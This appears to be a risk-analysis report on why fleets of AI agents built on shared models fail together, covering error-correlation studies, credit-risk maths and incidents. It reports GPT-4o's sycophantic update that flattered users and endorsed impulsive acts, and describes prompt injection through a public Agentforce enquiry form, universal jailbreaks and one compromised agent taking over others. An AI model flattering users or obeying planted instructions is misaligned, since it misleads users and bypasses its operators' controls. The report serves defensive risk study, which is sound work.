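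Copies of one model do not always fail together, because language models choose their words partly at random. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) analyses 22 of the most capable models of their time, each of which attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times under identical conditions. A model often succeeded at a task on one run and failed at it on another. A second attempt by the same model can therefore succeed where the first failed by chance, but it is much less likely to help on a task the model almost always gets wrong.

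### Failing together and giving the same wrong answer

The best-known figure on correlated errors comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which studied more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This figure leaves out every question that only one of the two got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often models fail together.

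Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, split correlated failure between two models into two rates. The first is how often both models are wrong when at least one is. The second is how often they give the same answer when both are wrong. Multiplying the two gives the share of questions on which both models make the same mistake, out of all questions that at least one gets wrong.

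Suppose two models each get 100 out of 1,000 questions wrong, with 20 of those in common, and give the same wrong answer to 12 of the 20. They then agree on 60% of the questions they both got wrong, the same rate as on the leaderboard. But both were wrong on only 11% of the 180 questions that at least one got wrong, and their φ is only 0.11. The 90% that Bhardwaj and colleagues found measures how often both fail when at least one does, so it can't be compared with the 60%, which measures how often they give the same wrong answer when both fail.

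Whether it matters that agents make the same error depends on the work they do. A company that pays for every wrong refund loses money whether or not the errors match. If three agents vote and at least two must give the same answer, a wrong answer wins only when at least two agents make the same error. In a market, errors in the same direction add up, while errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

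Kim and colleagues took the 60% figure from 71 models that answered 14,042 questions. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, which had 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. The second rate is lower, but it is about three times the chance rate, while the first is just under twice.

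They also simulated a hiring market in which language models ranked the applicants and each firm invited the top quarter to interview. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no invitation. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. The shared-task problem applies here too, since some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job.

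In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of similarity called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance).

Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Suppose two models each give the right option an average probability of 80%, on questions with four wrong options. By chance, they would agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on a wrong one 1% of the time, for a total of 65%. If their observed agreement is 79%, CAPA is (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.4. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

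Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models were more similar to each other on both benchmarks. CAPA's chance baseline assumes that every question is equally hard and every wrong option equally tempting, so a question with one very tempting wrong option makes all models look more alike. To test whether difficulty explained the trend, the researchers divided the questions by how many models answered them correctly. Similarity was roughly constant across these sets of questions and rose slightly for the hardest ones. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain why similarity rises with accuracy, but it may still account for part of the similarity at every level of accuracy.

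### Trading agents and false news

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied how correlated behaviour affects a market. They first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the asset's price and its true value. The remaining parts were correlated across models.

This correlation limits diversification in the same way as φ does for a fleet. The remaining part of a single model's trades had a variance of 0.021, and averaging over any number of models could not bring it below 0.010, which Ross and colleagues call the risk floor. The average trade of even a very large crowd of these models would therefore vary about as much as the average of two independent traders. Some of this variation is not error, because the scenarios also differed in price trends, volatility and analysts'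 views, and two competent traders would respond to some of that news in similar ways.

They then simulated a market for one asset whose true value started at $100, rose to $120 and later dropped to $90. With each of the three language models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as more traders running on the model replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The language-model traders behaved very similarly, but they had accurate information, so their trades pushed the price toward the true value.

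False commentary reversed the benefit. In every round, each agent read eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower estimate. If the true value was $120 and the price was $100, an agent that believed the comments would sell instead of buying. In markets made up entirely of language-model traders, the average gap between price and true value grew to five to seven times the gap in markets with only random traders. The share of trades in the right direction fell from 100% with harmless commentary to 68% for the Gemini model, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

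The false-commentary test shows how dangerous a shared source of information can be, but it is much weaker evidence about the danger of a shared base model. Every agent in a given market ran on the same model, and Ross and colleagues did not test whether a mixture of models would have resisted the comments better. All three models went badly wrong when tested separately, so a mixture of them would probably have offered little protection. The commentary was also extreme, because it was unanimous and included instructions.

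### Provider, architecture and capability

The studies seem to disagree about which models are most likely to fail together.

| Study | What it compares | Same provider | Same architecture | Higher capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Failures of agents on the same mission | No consistent effect once the models differ | Not tested | Not separated from the change of model |
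| Kim and colleagues | Matching answers when both are wrong | 2 to 7 points more | 8 points more | More matching |
| Goel and colleagues | Agreement beyond chance | Excluded from the main test | Appears less important than training | More similar |
| Chen | Failures on the same question | φ of 0.53 against 0.46, and 0.40 against 0.38 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ross and colleagues | Trades not explained by the price gap | No significant effect | Not tested | More correlated |

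The results on whether sharing a provider matters conflict less than they seem to. The two studies with the most models both found a small effect, and the studies that found none could easily have missed one that size. Ross and colleagues list two models from each of four providers, so any seven of them include only three same-provider pairs out of 21. They also treated the 21 pairs as independent observations, although each model appears in six of them, which makes their evidence on capability look stronger than it is.

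The name of the company behind a model is also a poor guide to how similar it is to other models. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An operator who bought one model from each company would have gained almost no diversity.

The effect of architecture, a model's internal design, is hard to separate from that of training because models with the same architecture in the leaderboard data often descend from the same original model. Goel and colleagues ran a small test with Falcon3 Mamba, which does not use the transformer design of most language models. Among versions trained to follow instructions, Falcon3 Mamba had a similarity of 0.11 to a Falcon transformer and about 0.06 to transformers from Meta and Mistral. The Falcon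 transformer was more similar to those two, at about 0.16 to 0.17. Instruction training raised the similarity of every pair, perhaps because developers use similar instruction data. A different architecture may therefore reduce similarity somewhat, but it doesn't remove what models learn from similar training.

Tieman and Markou compared 38 models by the text they write rather than by labels such as provider and architecture. They measured how much more two models' responses to the same open-ended prompts shrink when compressed together than separately, after allowing for length and the mix of characters. Pairs with less in common by this measure gave fewer matching wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even after adjustment for capability and similarity of meaning. The association was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22.

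In three of the studies, more capable models behave more alike, but part of this may come from how the studies measure similarity. As models improve, they stop failing on the easy questions, so the questions that two good models both get wrong are more likely to have a tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to being right.

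Better models can fail together less often even if the rise in correlation is real. If two models each fail 40% of the time with φ at 0.3, both fail on 23% of tasks. If their successors each fail 5% of the time with φ at 0.6, both fail on 3% of tasks. However, an operator who assumed independence would underestimate joint failures by a factor of 12 for the newer pair, compared with about 1.5 for the older pair.

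### Tests on newer models

The models in the handoff experiment failed about four missions in ten, so few companies would trust them with refunds. Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran 1,901 missions in which the first agent used a much stronger model, Grok 4.5, and the second used Mistral Small. The first agent failed only 33 missions, and the second failed all of those plus 80 others. If the failures were independent, we would expect about two joint failures. The ratio of observed to expected joint failures was about 17, compared with 2.5 for the two copies of Mistral Small. Because the two agents ran on different models, this result doesn't measure the effect of sharing one, and some of the second agent's failures may have come from the first agent's bad output.

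Chen tested up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and counted the tasks that every model failed.

| Task | Models | Tasks | Every model failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
| Harder competition mathematics | 67 | 298 | 13 (4.4%) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 |
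| Graduate-level science, written answers | Not stated | 79 | 10 (12.7%) |

The two science tests used the same material, but on the 79 questions in the last row, the multiple-choice version had no universal failures. Multiple choice hides joint failure because at least one model usually guesses right. If ten models guess blindly among four options, at least one is correct 94% of the time. Most of an agent's work is closer to the written version, so the multiple-choice studies may understate how often a large group of models fails together. But the counts are small. A panel of five language models also graded the written answers, so some of the ten failures could be due to errors the graders shared.

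Strong models can also repeat the errors they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions. All four got six of them wrong, and they tended to give the same shared wrong answers when asked again. An operator who treated repeated agreement as a sign of confidence would have trusted many of those answers. This evidence is only suggestive because there were so few questions.

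Evidence from agents that use tools is thinner. *ProbeAgent* (2026) searched for failures across 22 agent configurations, each a model with its surrounding software. It found 1,244 explained failures in 347 test environments. Related configurations had more kinds of failure in common. In one kind, an agent transferred a customer to a human and then skipped the required closing steps. Related configurations may share software as well as a model, so this finding does not show how much of the overlap comes from the model.

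None of these studies puts two copies of a frontier model through a controlled agent test like the one with Mistral Small. Chen's figures of 0.80 for copies and 0.42 for different models come closest, but they are for exam questions.

### When the agents have different tasks

Apart from the market simulations, nearly all of these measurements compare agents on the same task. This fits systems where one agent checks another's work or several agents vote on one case, but in the fleet of 100 customer-service agents, each agent usually has a different customer.

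If those customers' questions arrive at random, a shared base model is not enough to cause bad days. Suppose the model always fails on the same 1% of questions. All 100 agents share this weakness, but one agent getting such a question doesn't change the chance that another will. Their failures are then independent, even though φ would be 1 if they all received the same questions.

The handoff experiment provides some evidence for this. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked whether an agent's failure on one mission predicted its failure on the next, which was a fresh random draw. The correlation was at most about 0.05 in absolute value across all versions of the experiment, even though the model stayed the same between missions.

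The fleet's failures become correlated when many agents face the same difficulty at once. After a product recall, for example, all 100 agents could get the same unusual question in one morning. Correlations measured on identical tasks would then predict the damage much better than the agents' record on ordinary days.

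## Shared prompts, updates and exploits that hit a whole fleet

The agents in a fleet can all fail together, even on ordinary questions, if something they share suddenly changes, breaks or comes under attack. Reid and colleagues call it "monoculture collapse" when agents that run on similar models turn out to share a weakness.

### Documented cases

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI finished the release on Friday, and by Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each user's messages. On Monday they began restoring the previous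 version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing. Several changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they seem to have weakened the training signal that kept sycophancy in check. The automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. Although ChatGPT is a chatbot, any fleet of agents that always runs on the latest version of a model is exposed to bad updates in the same way.

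OpenAI's emergency edit also shows how widely a change to a shared prompt takes effect, and a mistake would spread just as fast. If the company with 100 refund agents mistyped the refund limit in their shared prompt as $500 instead of $50, every agent would apply the wrong limit from its next customer.

Shared application settings carry the same risk. Companies use Salesforce's Agentforce platform to run agents that read their customer records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, cites a flaw that affected all Agentforce agents and could have leaked customer data. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that Salesforce had fixed the flaw by 8 September 2025, partly by preventing agents from sending data to web addresses outside a trusted list.

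Researchers at the security firm Zenity later found a way around that protection. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes how an outsider could plant instructions in a public enquiry form, and an agent would follow them when it later read the entry. The attacker needed no password, and nobody at the target company had to click on anything. Zenity told Salesforce in June 2026, and Salesforce completed the fix on 18 August. The attack was a demonstration, and Poireault reports no actual theft.

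Some tools and protocols are shared more widely than a platform. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting agents to tools and data, and Trout and colleagues warn that a vulnerability in it could affect agents from many companies at once. The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* reports researchers' warnings about a flaw shared by coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes how four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, and traces all four attacks to one flaw.

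An attack on the base model can work on every copy because the copies are identical. If a message gets past the model's safeguards 70% of the time, any one agent might block it by chance, but it would work on about 700 out of 1,000 agents unless their prompts or permissions stopped it. The most powerful attack of this type is a universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues knew only of proof-of-concept attacks that could affect nearly all agents, and none had lasted or caused a major loss.

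A fleet can also stop because it loses access to its model. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for all its customers at once. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government gave no details, and Anthropic considered the demonstration it had seen of this bypass minor. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that access had returned by 1 July. A fleet that could run only on Fable 5 would have been idle for nearly three weeks, however high its agents' trust scores.

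The GPT-4o update and the suspension affected real users, although it is unclear how much money either cost them. The other cases were researchers' findings or demonstrations.

### Why a larger fleet does not dilute a common shock

Even a very large fleet would not absorb such events, as Nagaraj and Lee (2026) of the US Federal Reserve prove in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They split each agent's loss into two parts. One comes from ordinary failures, which are independent between agents and cause an average loss of μ per agent. The other comes from a common shock, which has probability p_sys in any period and causes an average loss of M per agent when it occurs.

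Nagaraj and Lee measure the danger by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst (1−τ) of cases. With τ at 99% and monthly data, this is the average over the worst 1% of months. As the fleet grows, the expected shortfall per agent tends to

M·p_sys/(1−τ) + μ.

The number of agents does not appear in the formula. Suppose a shock costs $1,000 per agent and has a 0.1% chance of happening each month, while ordinary failures cost an average of $10 per agent per month. If we count losses in units of $1,000, then M = 1 and μ = 1%. The worst 1% of months cost an average of

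1 × 0.001/0.01 + 0.01 = 0.11,

or $110 per agent. The expected loss over all months is 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011, or $11.

The $110 is the average loss per agent in the worst 1% of months. Out of 100,000 months, that is 1,000 months, including all 100 or so with a shock. In a very large fleet, ordinary losses average out to $10 per agent every month, so the 100 shock months cost $1,010 per agent and the other 900 cost $10, which averages to $110.

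Without the shock, a larger fleet would lose less per agent in its worst months. If each ordinary failure costs $1,000 and 1% of agents have one in a month, the worst 1% of months cost about $19 per agent in a fleet of 1,000 and $13 in a fleet of 10,000, and the figure keeps falling towards $10 as the fleet grows. With the shock, the cost per agent in those months can't fall below $110 at any fleet size.

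The formula holds only if p_sys is no greater than 1−τ. If shocks came in 2% of months, the worst 1% of months would all be shock months and would cost M + μ, not the 2M + μ that the formula gives. The result also depends on the average damage a shock does per agent. If differences in prompts and permissions reduced that damage to $300, the expected shortfall would be $40 instead of $110.

Nagaraj and Lee checked the theorem by simulating fleets of up to 2,048 agents, and the result came within 0.4% of the formula. The simulations confirm the mathematics but don't show how large the risk is, because they chose their parameters only for illustration.

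### Why the scores miss it

A shock with a 0.1% chance of happening each month happens about once every 83 years on average. The chance that it doesn't happen in a two-year period is 0.999²⁴, or about 98%, so almost no two-year record includes one.

Watching more agents does not improve an operator's estimate of how often a shock hits the whole fleet. A thousand agents produce 24,000 monthly results in two years, enough to estimate their ordinary failure rate of 1% to within about 0.13 percentage points. But those results cover only 24 months in which a shock could have occurred. If none did, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that shocks happen in fewer than about 12% of months.

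Even a score that fully accounted for the shock would barely change. If every agent fails in a shock, each agent's monthly failure probability rises from 1% to about 1.1%, and its trust score falls from 99.0% to 98.9%. For a large fleet, the same shock raises the average loss per agent in the worst 1% of months from $10 to $110.

An agent's long record may cover several versions of a model. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, all under the same name. An agent's successes before an update are weaker evidence about how it will behave afterwards.

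The GPT-4o update and the Fable suspension came less than 14 months apart, so shocks of some kind are probably much more common across the industry than once in 83 years. But they involved different providers, and the GPT-4o update made a chatbot flattering rather than making every agent in a fleet fail. Two such different events are a poor basis for estimating p_sys for a particular fleet.

### Contagion

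Contagion has to pass from one agent to another, unlike a common shock. *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a demonstration on Google's AI platform in which one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project.

Whether a compromise spreads widely depends on β, Nagaraj and Lee's symbol for the average number of other agents a compromised agent passes the problem to. If each agent is linked to ten others and each link transmits the problem 20% of the time, β is 10 × 0.2 = 2.

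The threshold is β = 1. If β is 0.5, each compromised agent compromises 0.5 others on average, so an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches an average total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 agents, whether the fleet has a thousand agents or a million. If β is above 1, a single compromised agent can start an outbreak that reaches a fixed share of the fleet.

Call that share S. An agent escapes only if no compromised agent passes the problem to it. On average, βS of them would do so, and in a large network with random links the chance that none does is e^(−βS). The share that doesn't escape is therefore

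S = 1 − e^(−βS).

With β = 2, the solution is S ≈ 0.797, since 1 − e^(−2 × 0.797) ≈ 0.797. A large outbreak would therefore compromise about 797 agents in a fleet of 1,000. About 80% of compromises that begin at a random agent lead to a large outbreak, and the rest die out after reaching a few agents.

Dividing the fleet into groups with no links between them limits how far an outbreak can spread. If the operator splits the 1,000 agents into four equal groups, an outbreak that starts in one group can reach only about 80% of that group, or 20% of the fleet. With 16 groups, it can reach about 5% of the fleet.

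This limit applies to each starting point separately, so an attacker who compromises one agent in each group can start an outbreak in all of them and reach 80% of the fleet again.

The groups have to be isolated from each other on every route by which a compromise can spread. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish technical links, such as shared passwords, from messages in which a compromised agent persuades another to do something harmful. If a compromised agent spreads the compromise to an average of 0.8 others through technical links and 0.4 through messages, the total of 1.2 is enough for an outbreak that reaches 31% of the fleet. An operator who checked only the technical links would find a β below 1 and consider the fleet safe.

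Adding the two numbers assumes that an agent compromised by a message can also spread the problem through technical links. If it can only send more messages, an outbreak requires at least one of the two numbers to exceed 1. Neither does in this fleet, so it would be safe. Nagaraj and Lee think the more dangerous assumption usually holds where agents share a workspace, because the harmful action is often writing something that other agents will read.

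### Why attackers look for shared flaws

An attacker can choose which flaw to look for and has good reason to choose one that many agents share. The fixed probability of a shock used so far does not account for this choice.

Suppose finding a flaw in a model costs an attacker $50,000, and exploiting it brings in $100 from each agent that runs on the model. If 9,000 agents run on model A and 1,000 on model B, a flaw in A is worth $850,000 after costs and a flaw in B is worth $50,000. The attacker would prefer A even if its flaw cost ten times as much to find. At $50,000 per flaw, attacking a model with fewer than 500 agents would lose money.

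Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the loss diversification can't remove rises with fleet size when an attacker's gain grows in proportion to the fleet but the cost of the attack does not. In that case, a larger fleet fails to dilute the shock and also makes an attack more likely. CDO issuers likewise sought out the risks that the rating models missed.

Popular models also get more attention from defenders. Anthropic, two governments and private organizations worked together to test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but it suspected that no model could yet resist jailbreaks perfectly.

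Security researchers have their own reason to look for widely shared flaws, since fixing one protects many users. Trout and colleagues observe that researchers found most of the documented vulnerabilities before anyone exploited them at scale. This is encouraging, but the documented cases may leave out flaws that thieves found, because thieves have reason to keep their discoveries secret while researchers usually publish theirs.

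### The insurers' counterpoints

Trout and colleagues, who include staff of insurers such as QBE and Generali, take the risk of a shared failure seriously and note that three companies provide the models for more than 80% of deployments. But they give three reasons why losses may be smaller than that concentration implies: developers fix flaws quickly, each provider offers several families of models, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider.

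Trout and colleagues argue that a hidden flaw has less time to do damage when developers rebuild large parts of the technology every few months. Salesforce's record partly supports this, because the company fixed both Agentforce flaws before the researchers published them. A provider can also repair every agent at once through their shared connection, as OpenAI did with its system prompt.

A patch limits how long a failure lasts, but not how many agents it hits at the start. OpenAI took about five days from starting the release to finishing the rollback, and Salesforce took at least seven weeks to fix the second Agentforce flaw. A company whose 1,000 agents each made one wrong $50 payment an hour would lose $6 million in five days and about $59 million in seven weeks. It might stop the agents much sooner, but only if the payments looked wrong to someone.

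Each patch can also introduce a new fault that the whole fleet shares. The GPT-4o failure came from an update meant to improve the model. Fast patching therefore defends well against known flaws but less reliably against unknown ones.

When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its other models kept running, so a customer who had already tested one of them could have switched without changing providers. This supports the insurers' point about several model families. But a provider's range of models does not protect a fleet whose agents all run on one model, and a different model would not by itself have closed the gap in Agentforce's controls.

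Spreading a fleet across models also helps less than it may seem. Suppose the operator from the earlier example moves half of its agents to a second model, and each model has an independent 0.1% chance of a shock each month.

| Large fleet, losses per agent | All agents on one model | Half on each of two models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a shock hits every agent in the same month | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
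| Chance that a shock hits at least half the agents | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 500 |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of months | $110 | $110 |
| Average loss in the worst 0.1% of months | $1,010 | about $510 |

Shocks are half as large but come twice as often, so the average loss in the worst 1% of months stays the same. The benefit appears only in rarer, more extreme months. An operator that could survive losing half its agents but not all of them would gain a great deal, while one that would be ruined by losing half would be worse off.

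Agents that run on different models can also fail together. Nagaraj and Lee consider a fleet whose agents share no model, prompt or tool but respond to each other's behaviour, more strongly under stress. In their example, each agent's loss rises by 10% of the other agents' average loss in normal periods and by 60% of it in the 3% of periods that are stressful. The average loss is about 0.29 in the worst 5% of periods, compared with 0.17 over all periods.

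Nobody has tested whether agents rely on each other more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment on herding in financial markets in which language models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for human professionals. Herding may therefore be weak in normal conditions, but the experiment did not test stressful ones.

A backup provider works best when a model stops responding, as Fable 5 did, because software can detect the outage and send requests elsewhere. It works much less well when the model keeps giving plausible but bad answers. After the GPT-4o release, an automatic switch that waits for an error message would not have reacted, and OpenAI's own staff monitored the model for two days before they were sure something was wrong.

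The backup may also have the same flaw. The Information reported a coding-agent flaw that affected products from four companies, so a developer who switched between those products could have remained exposed.

Even in a simple outage, many customers may need the same backup at the same time. If three providers of equal size shared the market and one went down, the other two would each have 50% more work to handle. A developer who tests switching to a backup on a quiet day learns whether the switch works, but not whether the backup will have enough capacity when everyone else switches too. Insurers do not yet rely on backups to contain the risk, since some policies still exclude large outages at model providers.

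## Applying the credit model to a fleet of agents

The one-factor model of loan defaults can describe a fleet of agents with the same formulas and new labels. As with the mortgage ratings, correct scores for individual agents can still lead to a badly wrong estimate for the fleet.

### The mapping, term by term

| Loans | Agents |
|---|---|
| A borrower defaults within the year | An agent fails on a given day or task |
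| Credit rating | Trust score |
| Hidden variable X, with default below a threshold | How well the agent copes with its work, with failure below a threshold |
| Common factor M, such as the economy | The state of the shared model: its version, any fault or attack, and how well it suits the requests now arriving |
| The borrower's own luck Z | The agent's own customer, and chance in how the model words its answers |
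| Share of the loan that the bank can't recover | Share of the damage that nobody can undo |
| Amount lent | What the agent can reach, such as money or records |
| Senior tranche | A design that tolerates a set number of failures |
| CDO made of CDO tranches | Agents checked by agents on the same model |

Nagaraj and Lee take the rows on losses from a standard banking formula. A bank's expected loss on a loan is the probability of default, times the share it can't recover, times the amount lent. For an agent, they multiply the probability of a harmful action by the share of the damage that nobody can undo and by the agent's reach.

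Suppose a refund agent makes ten decisions per case, each with a 0.1% chance of being harmful. The chance of at least one harmful decision is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%, and it roughly doubles if the agent makes twenty decisions before anyone checks. If a bad refund is $500, staff notice 80% of bad refunds in time, and they get the money back in 75% of those cases, they recover 60% of the money on average. A bad refund then costs the company an average of $200, and the expected loss is about $2 per case.

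Multiplying averages in this way works only if the three quantities are unrelated, and an attack can worsen all of them at once. It can make harmful actions more likely, hide them from the staff who would reverse them, and give the agent access to more accounts. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, the product of the averages was $838 per session, but the true average loss was $1,775. Attacks hit 3% of the sessions, and those sessions made up 98% of the costliest 1%.

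Nagaraj and Lee also calculated the reserve a fleet would need to cover its losses 99% of the time. It was $153 per agent for 256 independent agents and $782 per agent for 256 agents sharing one model. They chose the inputs for illustration, so the results show how the mechanism works but are weak evidence of the size of the risk in any real fleet.

The latent correlation ρ is harder to apply to agents. Lenders usually treat it as a property of a type of loan, but for agents it also depends on the work. M hardly varies from day to day while the agents get unrelated questions, but it can drop sharply when an event such as a product recall causes them all to get the same question. The same fleet can therefore have a low ρ one month and a high ρ the next.

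### Designs that tolerate a set number of failures

Many fleets, like a senior tranche, have a threshold. The company whose staff can take over from nine agents but not ten would run out of staff about once in 36,000 years if failures were independent. With ρ = 0.2, the exact loan calculation gives a daily chance of 0.73%, or about one day in 137.

A two-of-three vote is a smaller version of the same design. If each of the three agents fails 1% of the time independently, the vote fails when exactly two fail or all three do:

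3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.03%.

Now suppose that on 90% of tasks the three agents share a single outcome, so that they all succeed or all fail, and on the other 10% they fail independently. Each agent still fails 1% of the time, but the vote fails

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.03% = 0.90%

of the time, which is thirty times as often. The company pays for three agents and avoids only a tenth of the failures it would have had with one.

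The failure correlation φ in this example is 0.9, close to the 0.92 that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured for two copies of Mistral Small in a handoff. Their agents failed about 39% of the time, and at that rate the same degree of sharing makes much less difference:

| Each agent fails | Vote fails, independent agents | Vote fails, φ = 0.9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 33.8% | 38.5% | 1.1 |
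| 10% | 2.8% | 9.3% | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.90% | 30 |
| 0.1% | 0.0003% | 0.09% | 300 |

As with a pair of agents, assuming independence understates the vote's failure rate by a larger factor when trust scores are high. This is because the calculated failure rate falls with the square of p, while the rate of shared failures falls only in proportion to p.

The absolute error shrinks from 6.5 percentage points at p = 10% to 0.09 at p = 0.1%. A company that pays for each wrong refund may not mind a 0.09-point error, but it matters much more to a company that stopped reviewing payments because it had calculated 3 failures per million when the true number was about 900.

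The table holds φ at 0.9, but correlation might fall as agents improve. When p is 1%, the vote fails 1 + 32.6φ times as often as independence implies, so φ would have to fall to about 0.004 for the relative error to be as small as it is in the table when p is 39%. Nobody has yet measured φ for copies of an agent that fails only 1% of the time. The closest figure is 0.80, which Chen found for a strong model's repeated answers to exam questions. Kim and colleagues and Ross and colleagues both found that different models behaved more similarly as capability rose, which gives little reason to expect so large a fall.

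### Agents that check other agents

Adding another layer of agents can make the calculated risk tiny without changing the actual risk. The last row of the next table has nine agents, each of which fails 1% of the time. They form three panels of three, each panel votes, and the three results go to a final vote.

| Design | Failure rate if independent | Failure rate if all agents share one outcome on 90% of tasks |
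|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Vote of three agents | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 111 |
| Vote of three such votes | 1 in 3.8 million | 1 in 111 |

The second layer makes the system almost no safer, but an operator who assumes independence believes it has made the system about a thousand times safer. The error in the operator's estimate grows from a factor of 30 to about 34,000. CDOs made of CDO tranches had the same flaw because each round of repackaging removed the risks that differed between the pools and kept the ones they shared.

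Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026), in *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, describe an investment system with several such layers, in which 44 agents divide a portfolio among 18 types of asset. Some agents forecast returns and risks. Another 21 each propose a portfolio by a different method, then criticise and vote on each other's proposals. A chief investment agent combines the results. Ang and colleagues warn that if these agents share a base model, correlated errors could turn "apparent diversification across 21 methods into a single hidden bet".

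They point out that the portfolio methods run as ordinary code, so a flaw in the language model can't make 21 different formulas give the same answer. They see the danger in the steps where a model exercises judgement. But many of the methods also start from the same return forecasts, which come from agents earlier in the process. A bad forecast would affect every method that uses it, even if the later agents ran on different models. Similarly, the rating agencies' CDO groups used another group's mortgage bond ratings as inputs.

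When Ang and colleagues ran the system in March 2026, the chief investment agent favoured portfolios close to the average of all 21 proposals. They defend this as a cautious choice when returns are hard to predict. It protects against errors that differ between methods, since those partly cancel. But an error that the methods share moves the average, so portfolios that avoided it look like outliers.

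The comparison with CDOs may make checkers look less useful than they are. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' handoff test, the second agent did its own part of the task and did not review the first agent's work. Spotting a mistake can be easier than avoiding it, so a checker on the same model might catch more errors than a φ of 0.92 suggests. An operator would have to measure how many more, because the two agents' scores don't show it.

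### Does adding a measured correlation repair the score?

An operator who knows that agents don't fail independently could measure the correlation and put it into the credit model. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, do this with the Gaussian copula, citing Li's paper on default correlation. They had language models judge whether statements based on medical exams, general-knowledge tests and film reviews were true or false, and they report that the copula captured the models' errors well.

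They also prove that adding more models can't remove all the error. If every model has the same failure probability p, below 50%, and every pair has the same latent correlation ρ, the error rate of a very large panel approaches

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ ).

This is Vasicek's formula for the chance that more than half of a large loan pool defaults. It applies here because a majority vote fails when more than half of the voters do. With p = 1%, a very large panel would fail about once in 10 million tasks if ρ is 0.2, once in 2,000 if ρ is 0.5, and once in 215 if ρ is 0.8. The result is as sensitive to ρ as the ratings of senior tranches were. An operator who used 0.4 when the true value was 0.5 would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about four.

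The good fit that Turkmen and colleagues report is encouraging for models that make many mistakes, such as those in one of their examples, which are individually right between 66% and 83% of the time. It is harder to know whether the same copula predicts the rare joint failures of much better agents, and rare events are what the mortgage ratings were wrong about.

#### The study of 67 models

For a few months, Chen's study of 67 models from 21 providers seemed to answer that question. A Gaussian copula predicted that all the models would fail together on 2.3% of the competition mathematics problems, less than half the published figure of 5.2% (17 of 330).

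The study's web page, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), withdrew that result in September 2026 after an audit traced all 17 failures to errors in the evaluation. Sixteen were grading errors, with reference answers such as "x=5" or "864 inches²" that no response could match, and the other was an answer that had been cut off. The corrected count is 0 of 330.

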